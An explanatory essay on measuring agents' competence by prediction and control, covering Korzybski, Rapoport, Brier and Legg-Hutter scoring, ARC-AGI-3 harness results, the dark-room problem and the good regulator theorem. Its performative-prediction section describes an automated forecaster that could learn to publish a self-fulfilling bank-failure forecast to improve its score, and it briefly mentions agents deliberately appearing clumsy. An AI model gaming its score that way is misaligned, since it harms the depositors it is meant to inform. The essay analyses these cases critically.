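# Prediction and Control as a Measure of an Agent's Competence or Sanity

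## What does it mean to judge an agent by prediction and control?

Judging an agent by prediction and control means asking how well it forecasts what will happen around it and how reliably it brings about what it aims at. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers have each arrived at some version of this test, for people, for animals, for machines and lately for AI systems. The reasoning behind it comes down to three claims:

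1. A good internal model tracks reality.
2. A model that tracks reality shows itself in prediction and control.
3. Prediction and control therefore measure how competent, or how sane, the agent is.

Judging an agent by prediction and control is appealing because anyone can check the results, whereas nobody can directly compare another mind with the world. An observer can write down a forecast and wait for the event, or watch whether a ship reaches its berth. If the three claims hold, the observer can use such results to grade an agent without sharing its opinions or knowing how it works.

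### The terms, and a harbour pilot

An *agent* is anything that takes in information and acts on its surroundings. People, animals, controllers such as thermostats, and AI systems are all agents. An agent's *environment* is everything outside it that it can observe or affect. Its *internal model* is whatever inside it carries information about how the environment behaves and responds to action. This definition is deliberately loose, so a set of equations, a trained habit or a pattern of connections in a neural network counts if it carries that information.

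*Prediction* means assigning a probability P(o | h, a) to each possible outcome o, given the agent's action a and the history h of its observations. The formula includes the action because many forecasts depend on it, as a forecast of a ship's heading depends on how the rudder is turned. *Control* means bringing about a chosen outcome and maintaining it despite disturbances. A *policy* is the rule that determines an agent's actions from its observations and goals.

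A harbour pilot, the local expert who boards an arriving ship and guides it in, needs both prediction and control. Suppose the ship draws 10.5 metres and has to cross a sandbar where the chart gives a depth of 9 metres at the lowest tides. The pilot predicts that the tide will add 3 metres at two o'clock, which leaves 1.5 metres under the keel. The pilot then controls the ship, holding it in the channel against a cross-current and a gusting wind. The two skills overlap, but the pilot can predict the tide without controlling it, and can correct for gusts that no one could have forecast.

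*Competence* is reliable success at a stated range of tasks that is due to the agent and not to luck. If a lucky current carries a ship into its berth, that isn't evidence of the pilot's competence, and a pilot who is excellent in one harbour may do badly in another. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, a post on an AI alignment forum, comes close to this definition. It argues that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for general intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, better describes competence, because an agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals even though it thinks as well as before. This argument is about words, and no experiment supports it, but it also applies to the ship. If the rudder jams, the pilot loses control even though the tide forecast is as good as before, so a poor result may be due to the equipment rather than the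 pilot.

The same post describes a limiting case in which an agent has direct access to every component of its environment. Such an agent could set the state it wanted without prediction or perception. One reader described the reverse, a system that watches the world and forms highly accurate beliefs but has neither the power nor the wish to change anything. Neither is a realistic agent, but a single score for "prediction and control" would not show the difference between them.

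Three more terms concern what an agent does with its competence. An *ability*, which AI researchers call a capability, is what an agent can do under suitable conditions, and its *exercise* is the use of that ability on a particular occasion. A sleeping pilot who knows the channel has the ability but isn't exercising it. A *disposition*, or propensity in the case of AI systems, is what an agent tends to do in given circumstances. A pilot who skilfully steers to a smuggler's cove has the ability a shipowner needs but is disposed to use it in a way the shipowner doesn't want.

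### Three senses of sanity

In everyday speech, calling someone "sane" is a comment on their judgement. A deckhand who calls it insane to cross a sandbar at low water means that the plan ignores obvious facts, not that whoever proposed it has a mental disorder. Clinicians rarely use the word, since they diagnose particular disorders. The closest clinical idea is contact with reality, which is weak in someone who holds to a delusion against all evidence or hears voices that nobody else hears. Both senses centre on whether a mind's beliefs respond to evidence.

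Lawyers use "sanity" differently, to mean being answerable for an act, which depends on the person's state of mind at the time. A ship's pilot who is very bad at predicting tides can still be fully answerable for a wreck. Lawyers also use "competence" more narrowly, to mean the capacity to stand trial or to make a particular decision. The three claims concern what the everyday and clinical senses have in common. It is much less clear whether they apply to the legal sense at all.

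### Watson: the psychologist as predictor

The pairing of prediction with control has a well-known source in psychology. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, wrote that the theoretical goal of psychology "is the prediction and control of behavior". The article later became a touchstone of the discipline, though Lattal and Rutherford, in *John B. Watson's Behaviorist Manifesto at 100*, describe its first reception as lukewarm.

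In Watson's programme, the psychologist predicts the organism's behaviour. He wrote that in a finished psychology one could work out the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response. His example was a study, on the Tortugas islands, of birds he had never before seen alive. He could describe much of their behaviour but had little success in producing it at will, because he did not control their food, water, light or temperature. Using the nest and the egg as stimuli gave him some control.

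Watson noted in passing that an organism's adjustments to its environment may be very adequate, or so inadequate that it barely stays alive. That is a rough scale of competence. But he wanted psychologists to stop talking about mind and mental states altogether, and that would include an internal model. To get from his article to the three claims, one has to treat the organism as the predictor and then credit its success to something inside it.

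### Korzybski: from structure to sanity

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States after the First World War, took both steps. He founded the General Semantics movement with *Science and Sanity* (1933), whose best-known sentence is "the map is not the territory". *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a March 2026 essay by a map scholar, transcribes the passages around that sentence and shows how much of them later writers left out.

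Korzybski's example, which he first gave in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931, was a map of Paris, Dresden and Warsaw, which lie in that order from west to east. If the map puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw, anyone who uses it to travel from Dresden to Warsaw will expect to pass through Paris, and will not. The map has the wrong structure, by which Korzybski meant the wrong order and relations among its parts. A map is not the territory, he wrote in 1933, but a correct one has a similar structure, "which accounts for its usefulness". He argued that the same is true of language. If its structure is unlike that of the world and of our own nervous system, "our verbal predictions are not verified empirically", and we cannot be rational or adjusted. He therefore treated accurate prediction, which results from similar structure, as a condition of sanity.

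The slogan keeps only the negative half of Korzybski's claim. S. I. Hayakawa, who popularised the movement, restated its premises in 1939: the map is not the territory, it does not show all of the territory, and people can go on making maps of maps indefinitely. He left out similarity of structure, and *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* reports that later commentators quote his version as Korzybski's own. People now use the phrase to warn against mistaking a description for the thing described. Korzybski accepted that warning, but he was mainly interested in why some maps work.

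The essay also points out that Korzybski shifts between a language as a whole and the particular statements people make in it. This leaves a gap in a test by prediction, because a journey can show that "Dresden lies between Paris and Warsaw" is false, but not that German is. At most, a language makes certain mistakes easier, and he would have needed separate evidence that it does.

Korzybski thought sanity was a matter of degree. Kodish's biography *Korzybski* (2011) explains that, in Korzybski's view, a map can only be more or less similar to its territory, and so gives more or less predictability; no map is perfect, and the most definite lesson comes from finding where one fails to fit. In *Toward a new general system of evaluation and predictability*, written in 1947, he held that psychiatric patients and "normal" people differ in degree and not in kind. Hospital staff ask a new patient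 who he is, where he is and what the date is, and Korzybski thought that many people outside hospitals would fail a subtler version of the test. His example was someone in Chicago in 1947 who reacts as though the situation were one he had met in Seattle in 1926.

Korzybski's evidence was thin. He reported that an army doctor had applied his methods to more than 7,000 cases of combat exhaustion, but he gave no comparison with soldiers who went without them, so the figure doesn't show whether the methods worked. *Semantics* (1938) criticized his larger theory, accusing him of blaming wars, revolution, insanity and prostitution on bad habits of language, and called this an inverted belief in verbal magic. The objection is strong, because a government can fail to foresee a depression for lack of figures that better grammar would not have supplied.

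In *The Criterion of Predictability* (1945), Anatol Rapoport called predictability "the only yardstick of truth". He proposed translating every proposition into predictions. The proposition is true to the extent that the predictions come true, false if they don't, and meaningless if no one can state any. He defined knowledge as the most predictability from the fewest assumptions, and sanity as harmony between will and reality. His definition of sanity involves control as well as prediction, since "will" covers what the agent is trying to do.

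Rapoport also asked whether there might be a language of experience so universal that one could call those outside it insane and be justified in removing their influence. He suggested the grasp of order and structure, such as knowing that 3 is more than 2 or that B stands between A and C. Almost everyone passes that test, including most psychiatric patients. A test strict enough to distinguish between people would have to use richer predictions, and people might well not agree on those as widely as his argument requires.

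Rapoport also noticed that people can cause or prevent what is predicted about their own actions. A man who says that a stone will now fly in an arc, and then throws it, has both forecast the event and caused it. If Smith learns from a perfect instrument that Jones is about to raise his arm, and tells him, Jones can keep his arm down. From this Rapoport concluded that an agent is less free when others can predict it and more free when it can predict itself. A pilot who announces that the ship will be alongside by three is likewise partly forecasting and partly promising.

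### Yudkowsky: beliefs that rule something out

The version most familiar to people who work on AI safety applies to single beliefs. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, asked readers to check each belief by what it leads them to expect. Two people who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound when no one is there may expect a tape recorder left beside it to record the same thing. If so, they disagree only about what the word "sound" means.

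In Yudkowsky's account, a belief can help predict a sensation without being about one. If you drop a bowling ball from a building 120 metres high, you can use your beliefs about gravity and the building's height to predict where a clock's second hand will be when you hear the crash. With gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared, the fall lasts √(2 × 120 / 9.8), or about 4.9 seconds, so a hand that started at twelve should be close to one. Including the time the sound takes to reach you raises the estimate to about 5.3 seconds. Yudkowsky argued that the old theory that a substance called phlogiston causes fire made no such predictions, because its adherents fitted it to each fire afterwards. He suggested that it is better to ask what a belief rules out.

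The test in Yudkowsky's essay is weaker than Rapoport's. If a pilot is sure that high tide comes at noon when it comes at two, the false belief still passes, because it rules out some observations. The test is whether a belief can be checked against experience, not whether it is correct. The essay also doesn't discuss control.

### Where the three claims could break

Does success at prediction show that a model tracks reality? Rapoport retells a parable by the physicist James Jeans about a hermit whose only contact with the world is a radio that gives the names and positions of ships. After years of listening, he can forecast the next signal very closely, but one might object that he still doesn't know what a ship is. Rapoport replied that this objection presupposes somebody who has seen ships, and that nobody is in that position towards reality as a whole. His reply may dismiss the question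 rather than answer it. A pilot may also be able to hold a course just by keeping two lights on the shore in line, without the model of the harbour that many readers of control theory's "good regulator theorem" suppose is necessary.

A pilot who is asleep, or who has a reason to look clumsy, can have a good model without showing it. How could an examiner tell either from a pilot who does not know the channel? Could a bad pilot score well by working only in an easy harbour, or by making forecasts too vague to fail?

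What would a high score measure? A pilot might bring ships in safely for thirty years while believing, against all evidence, that the neighbours are poisoning his tea. Is he sane, and which of his predictions should count? Korzybski thought that people who judge the world accurately are saner, and the psychologist George Kelly implied the same when he defined disorder by a person's continued use of ideas that events keep refuting. Were they right? Would any such score help a court decide whether someone is responsible for an act? And if a pilot predicts and steers faultlessly, can the shipowner tell from that which harbour he will take the ship to?

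## How are prediction and control scored, and can a poor agent score well?

### Scoring prediction

A forecaster who says that rain is "possible" can never turn out wrong, so examiners ask for probabilities and compare them with what happened. They commonly use the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For N forecasts of whether something will happen, it is

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

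Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and so on. Suppose it rains on 3 days out of 10, and she says 30% every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. A colleague says 90% on the three wet days and 10% on the seven dry ones. Each of his forecasts misses by 0.1, so his score is 0.01. He is slightly less well calibrated than she is, because it rained on all of his 90% days and none of his 10% days. But unlike hers, his forecasts help people decide which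 days to take an umbrella.

Meteorologists separate these qualities by writing the Brier score as miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. Resolution is high when the weather differs greatly between days given high forecasts and days given low ones. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Her score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and his is 0.01 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.01.

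The uncertainty term makes raw scores from different places hard to compare. In a desert where it rains on 1 day in 100, someone who says 1% every morning scores 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, slightly better than the 0.01 scored by the skilled colleague in the wetter town. Forecasters correct for this with a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the score for always quoting the local average. The colleague gets 1 − 0.01/0.21, or about 0.95, and the desert forecaster gets 0.

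It is hard to cheat the Brier score by shading one's forecasts. If an event's real probability is q and the forecaster publishes p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on what she publishes, and it is zero when p equals q, so she does best on average by publishing exactly what she believes. This assumes that publishing p does not change q, which is true of rain but not of every event.

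### Scoring control

Control is harder to score, because agents want different things. A pilot who anchors offshore all week has failed if the shipowner wanted the cargo landed, but not if the owner was waiting for a better price. Legg and Hutter got round this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by putting the goal into the environment, as a stream of numerical rewards that the agent tries to collect. Their score for an agent with policy π is

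Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. μ is one of those environments, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so it is 1/1,024 for an environment with a 10-bit program and about one in a million for one with a 20-bit program.

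Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable, because an average over every possible world ranks agents only if some worlds count for more. For example, if all eight possible sequences of wet and dry over three days count equally, any rule for predicting the third day from the first two will be right in exactly four of them. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple worlds, citing Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

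A more damaging objection comes from mathematics. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the *reference machine* that runs it. For many purposes this hardly matters, because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, the bits are in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, considers languages in which the shortest programs describe a world that gives reward only while the agent follows one particular policy, and never again once it deviates. If the policy is "always turn left", then on that reference machine an agent that always turns left scores close to the maximum, and a flexible learner that tries turning right scores very badly. Leike and Hutter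 concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states the same dependence in milder terms. An agent has the maximum score exactly when its policy is optimal under the chosen weights. The score therefore measures how well an agent suits someone's assumptions about which worlds are likely, which is still worth measuring. It is also difficult to use in practice because no procedure can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Joel Veness later worked out an approximation.

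*Empowerment* avoids rewards altogether. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much influence an agent could have over what it later observes. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the capacity of a communication channel that runs from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

𝔈(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), taken over every way of choosing actions

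Here s is the present state, A is the action and S′ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. I is mutual information, the number of bits that S′ reveals about A. In a room with four exits that lead to four distinguishable places, someone who picks an exit at random can tell which one they took from where they end up, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the exits lead to the same corridor, there are only three distinguishable outcomes and empowerment drops to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. In a locked room where every action leaves the person in the same state, empowerment is 0, a case that *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) also describes. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that influence the agent cannot observe does not add to empowerment, so a blindfolded person who can't tell the corridors apart has less of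 it than someone who can see.

These figures are the same for anyone with the same body and senses. A chess champion and a toddler who can both reach the four door handles both have 2 bits, because the "max" in the definition covers every way of acting that is physically open to the agent, including ways it would never think of. If a hairpin would open the lock, the exit counts even for a prisoner who has never picked a lock. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes this explicit for a person working alongside a robot, explaining that the maximising policy is used to score the state, not to predict what the person will do. Empowerment therefore measures the situation at least as much as the skill. That can be useful to someone designing a building or a robot assistant, but it can't identify the better of two pilots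 on the same bridge.

Theorists also score control by *regret*, the gap between what an agent achieves and the best anyone could have achieved. Some theorems about internal models assume a bound on regret.

### ARC-AGI-3: control in unfamiliar games

Nobody can run an agent in every computable environment, so practical tests use a small set of environments. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to compare AI systems with people, uses 135 small video games. *Schema* (2026), a paper about an AI system that plays them, explains that each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid and that the player has to discover through interaction both how the game works and what counts as winning. Later levels recombine what the earlier ones introduced. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for its own evaluations and another 55 for a competition.

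Most benchmarks count correct answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced this one, treats intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions an agent needs in an environment it is meeting for the first time. If people need h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

min(1, (h/a)²)

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an agent taking twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% of the credit. One that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that squaring the ratio of human to agent actions is meant to penalise brute-force search, that beating the human baseline earns no bonus, and that later levels carry more weight. Only actions that change the game count, so an agent can think as long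 as it likes between moves.

The Decoder reported in March that the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize described it in September as the median among players who finished the level. The median is easier to beat, so a claim that a machine outperforms people depends partly on which baseline is used.

The leading models all scored below 1% in March. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 held the record at 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same new model on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

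The difference lay in the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played so badly. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games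 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the reasoning setting. It scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning, but 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out this 34-point gap. It also corrected TNW's earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the two figures came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score on the semi-private games rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

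Astra has different information to work with under each harness, so the two combinations of model and harness are in effect different agents, and neither score is the "real" one. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. A score therefore partly reflects how hard the tester worked to bring out the agent's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation.

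ARC Prize reports that Astra learns how the games work. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording the objects, their rules and the next moves in order. With the Provider Adapter, at maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but it did so for only about six months. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations people deal with.

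### Luck, wealth and helpers

A forecaster can get a perfect Brier score by luck. If he tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 100% and 0% for each of ten events, his chance of being right every time is 1 in 1,024. Among 10,000 people who try this, about ten will succeed, and those ten are likely to publicize their scores. After ten more events, almost certainly none of them will still have a perfect score, since the chance of guessing all twenty correctly is about one in a million. Luck is the easiest of the problems to deal with, provided someone also keeps the records of the people who failed.

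Wealth can give an agent more control without showing that the agent is more skilled. A shipowner who can hire three tugs will bring more ships safely alongside than one who can't, and his extra control over where they end up is real, but he hasn't shown that he could dock a ship himself. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, not money, so a developer can spend as much as it likes on computation between moves. Astra's run at 62.7% cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game if that covered all 55 semi-private games. Human participants received about $13 for each game they attempted. Higher spending doesn't always bring a higher score, since Astra cost nearly $50,000 with the Standard harness and no extra reasoning, and scored 35.2%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* records that the competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, limits spending directly by allowing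 one graphics processor for nine hours without an internet connection.

A poor agent can score well if people build their own understanding into it. ARC Prize did this on purpose with its "Human Intelligence Harness", which contains as much human knowledge of the games as possible. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 95.3% on the public set, but most of that competence belongs to the people who wrote the harness. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The failure on the unfamiliar game showed that the high score reflected the skill of the people who had prepared the agent.

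In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are open to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This roughly separates an agent's own abilities, such as memory, from knowledge of the task that someone else supplies.

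### The dark room

An agent can also improve its prediction score by going where there is little to predict. Someone who sits in a sealed, unlit room and forecasts darkness with 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0. The skill score can't correct for this, because always forecasting the local average also gives a Brier score of 0, and 1 − 0/0 is undefined.

This case is best known as an objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain. Friston holds that living things perceive and act to keep their long-run *surprise* low. The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the creature's model gives it. In practice, brains keep surprise low by reducing errors in their predictions. Critics reply that if animals did only this, they would find a dark corner and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*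 quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who takes the biological futility of such a life as proof that perception and action must have some further purpose.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark argued in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) that the objection confuses two quantities. One is H[S], the average unpredictability of the sensory signals, which is very low in a dark room. The other is H[S|m], the average surprise of those signals to a creature with a particular model m, and only this second quantity matters in the theory. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* says the model contains expectations from evolution and experience, including an aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 1 in 8 to a busy street and 1 in 1,000 to a day in total darkness. The street then carries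 3 bits of surprise and the dark room about 10, so the person goes out. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might well stay in the dark room.

The reply works as a defence of the theory, but it uses "expectation" in an unusual sense. A prisoner in an unlit cell knows that tomorrow will be dark. If she still counts as "expecting" light and food, the word covers what she needs as well as what she foresees, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* refers explicitly to prior preferences. An examiner grading forecasts can score only what the prisoner foresees, and on that basis she is a perfect forecaster. The objection therefore still applies to prediction as a test of competence, even if it fails against Friston's account of why animals move about.

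Scoring control as well as prediction helps identify poor agents that predict well. An agent in a sealed room can get a perfect Brier score, but its empowerment is 0 bits, so an examiner who looks at both numbers will notice that something is odd. However, a person can score well on both by retreating to a small enough world, such as a model railway in the attic where they can predict and control every train.

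### Forecasts that cause what they forecast

The proof that honest forecasts get the best Brier score assumed that a forecast doesn't affect the event. Forecasts of bank failures can violate that assumption. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton used a run on a solvent bank as an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Depositors hear that the bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail.

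Suppose a well-known analyst has to publish a probability that a certain bank will fail this year. If she publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank does fail with probability 5%. If she publishes 98%, they panic and it fails with probability 98%. Either forecast is perfectly calibrated, so the (p − q)² part of her expected score is zero in both cases and only q(1 − q) remains:

- publishing 5% gives 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
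- publishing 98% gives 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196

A lower Brier score is better, so the analyst improves hers by ruining the bank. This doesn't require malice, since an automated forecaster trained only to lower its Brier score could arrive at the same policy by trial and error. The logarithmic score, another common rule, has the same problem. It gives a larger penalty when the forecaster assigned a lower probability to what happened, and the average penalty is about 0.29 bits for the 5% forecast and 0.14 bits for the 98% one. Her score improves under both rules because ruining the bank makes the outcome nearly certain, and therefore easier to forecast.

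Juan Perdomo and colleagues generalized the problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a forecasting rule *performatively stable* if it is still the best rule for the world that results from using it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other available rule has a lower average loss once the world has reacted. In the bank example, 5% and 98% are both stable, but only 98% is optimal. An analyst who starts near either figure and keeps correcting her forecasts against events may settle there without learning that the other was possible.

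Stricter tests of calibration have the same problem. Multicalibration, for example, requires forecasts to be calibrated within many groups of cases as well as overall. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can meet such a standard, after the world has reacted to its forecasts, and still have the worst loss of any forecaster available. In the bank example, if publishing a forecast of 50% unsettled depositors just enough for the bank to fail half the time, that forecast would be perfectly calibrated too, with an expected score of 0.25.

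*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the economic sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who argued in 2003 that the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, "made itself true" because traders began to act on it. MacKenzie later distinguished models that people merely use, models whose use changes behaviour, and models that become more accurate because their use makes the world more like the model. A trader who compared the formula with market prices after prices had moved toward it would have found a good fit, and could easily have concluded that options had always been priced that way.

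One can describe the analyst's success as control instead of prediction, like that of Rapoport's man who forecasts the flight of a stone and then throws it. But the depositors wanted to know how safe their money was, and if she publishes 98%, she gets her good score by making their money less safe. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) examines cases where forecasts affect outcomes only through the published number. In such cases, the examiner can ask her to seal her forecasts until the year is over. Depositors then can't react to them, so she again scores best by reporting what she believes, but the forecasts can't warn anyone.

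### Many environments, chosen by someone else

An obvious remedy for these problems is to average an agent's results over many environments chosen by someone else. Averaging greatly reduces the effect of luck. If an agent's scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 40 points, its average over 55 independent games has a standard error of only about 5 points. Having an examiner choose the environments also stops the agent from retreating to the dark room or the attic, although the examiner must still avoid choosing mostly dark rooms.

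The remedy only partly solves the problem of helpers. It exposes those who prepared the agent for particular environments, as in the Duke test, but a general-purpose helper goes along to every environment and raises every score. The remedy does nothing about self-fulfilling forecasts. If the analyst publishes her forecasts for a hundred banks in a hundred towns, and each town reacts as the first did, forecasting a 98% chance of failure still gives her the better expected score in every town. She would then expect 98 failures instead of 5. Sealed forecasts help, and so does judging her by an outcome that someone else has chosen, such as how many banks survive.

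Environments can also be numerous without being very different. When Claude Opus 5 set its July record, ARC Prize credited stronger reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Anthropic had developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and compared its result with one from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. One private benchmark is slim evidence, but it shows that keeping individual games secret is not enough if developers know what kind of game to expect.

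Whoever chooses the list also chooses the weights, so Leike and Hutter's objection still applies, in a milder form. Suppose one pilot succeeds on 90% of arrivals in calm harbours and 30% in stormy ones, while another succeeds on 60% in both. The first pilot wins by 78% to 60% if four-fifths of the test takes place in calm harbours, but loses by 60% to 42% if four-fifths takes place in stormy ones. More trials in the same proportions would make these averages more precise without settling which pilot is better. A shipowner who knows where his ships are going can set the test's proportions to match, or calculate his own average if the examiner publishes the results for each harbour.

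## Must an agent that controls its environment contain a model of it?

The best-known argument that an agent must contain a model of the environment it controls is the *good regulator theorem*, from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). The paper is by Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, and W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They wrote that designers had regarded a model as one of many ways to build a complex regulator, but that their theorem showed it was necessary. The theorem has been cited more than 1,700 times, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people still disagree about what it shows.

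### What Conant and Ashby proved

A regulator is an agent whose task is to keep some outcome steady. In Conant and Ashby's setting, a disturbance occurs, the regulator chooses an action, and the two together determine the outcome. Suppose a pilot wants to keep a ship in the middle of a channel where the current may push it left, push it right or do nothing. The table gives the ship's resulting position.

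| Current | Steer left | Steer straight | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes left | far left | left | centre |
| None | left | centre | right |
| Pushes right | centre | right | far right |

If the three currents are equally likely and the pilot always steers straight, the ship ends up left, centre or right, each a third of the time. Conant and Ashby measured this variation by its *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to report the outcome. Here the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6. If the pilot steers against the current, the ship always ends up in the centre, so the entropy is 0.

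The theorem concerns regulators that reach the lowest possible entropy of outcomes. Suppose a pilot sometimes ends up in position A and sometimes in position B under the same current, and that A occurs on 60% of all trips and B on 40%. The entropy is 0.97 bits. If the pilot could make a tenth of all trips end in A instead of B, it would fall to 0.88 bits. Shifting trips towards the more common outcome always lowers the entropy, and if the two are equally common, a shift either way lowers it. A regulator at the minimum therefore gets a single outcome from each disturbance. It might still choose randomly between two actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby excluded that as unnecessary complexity. The remaining regulator's action is a function of the disturbance, and they called that function a model. In the table, the model is informative because anyone who can see the wheel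 can tell which way the current is running.

If the pilot has a fourth action, dropping an anchor that holds the ship in the centre whatever the current does, then always dropping anchor also keeps the entropy of the ship's position at 0. The pilot's action is still a function of the current, because each current leads to one action, so the pilot is a model of the current by Conant and Ashby's definition. But watching the pilot gives 0 bits of information about the current, because the action is the same every time.

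"Good" is an odd word for a regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes, because outcomes can be consistently bad. A pilot who ran every ship onto the same rock would have an entropy of 0.

### Wentworth's repair and Thobani's worry

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He objects, among other things, that the proof gives the regulator the disturbance directly, so a device that merely copied its input to its output could count as a model without inferring anything.

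In Wentworth's own version, the regulator receives some evidence early, keeps a limited memory of it, and learns only later which task it faces. Suppose a ship's pilot studies the tide tables at home and gets the day's orders on the quay. If the order is always to cross the bar at noon when it is safe, the pilot has to remember only whether noon is safe. If the order may name any hour and any ship, the pilot has to remember how deep the water is likely to be at every hour. Wentworth proved that if the tasks are varied enough, a regulator that acts optimally and stores no more than it needs must store exactly the probabilities that the evidence supports. The tasks are varied enough if any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions on at least one task. The regulator has to keep a model because the possible tasks vary and its memory is limited.

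The philosopher Imran Thobani makes a broader objection in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024). He argues that the theorem defines an internal model so permissively that the definition covers systems that do not use one, so the theorem gives no evidence that models are necessary. In his view, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. The anchored pilot fails this test because the habit of dropping anchor does not predict the current.

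### Control without prediction
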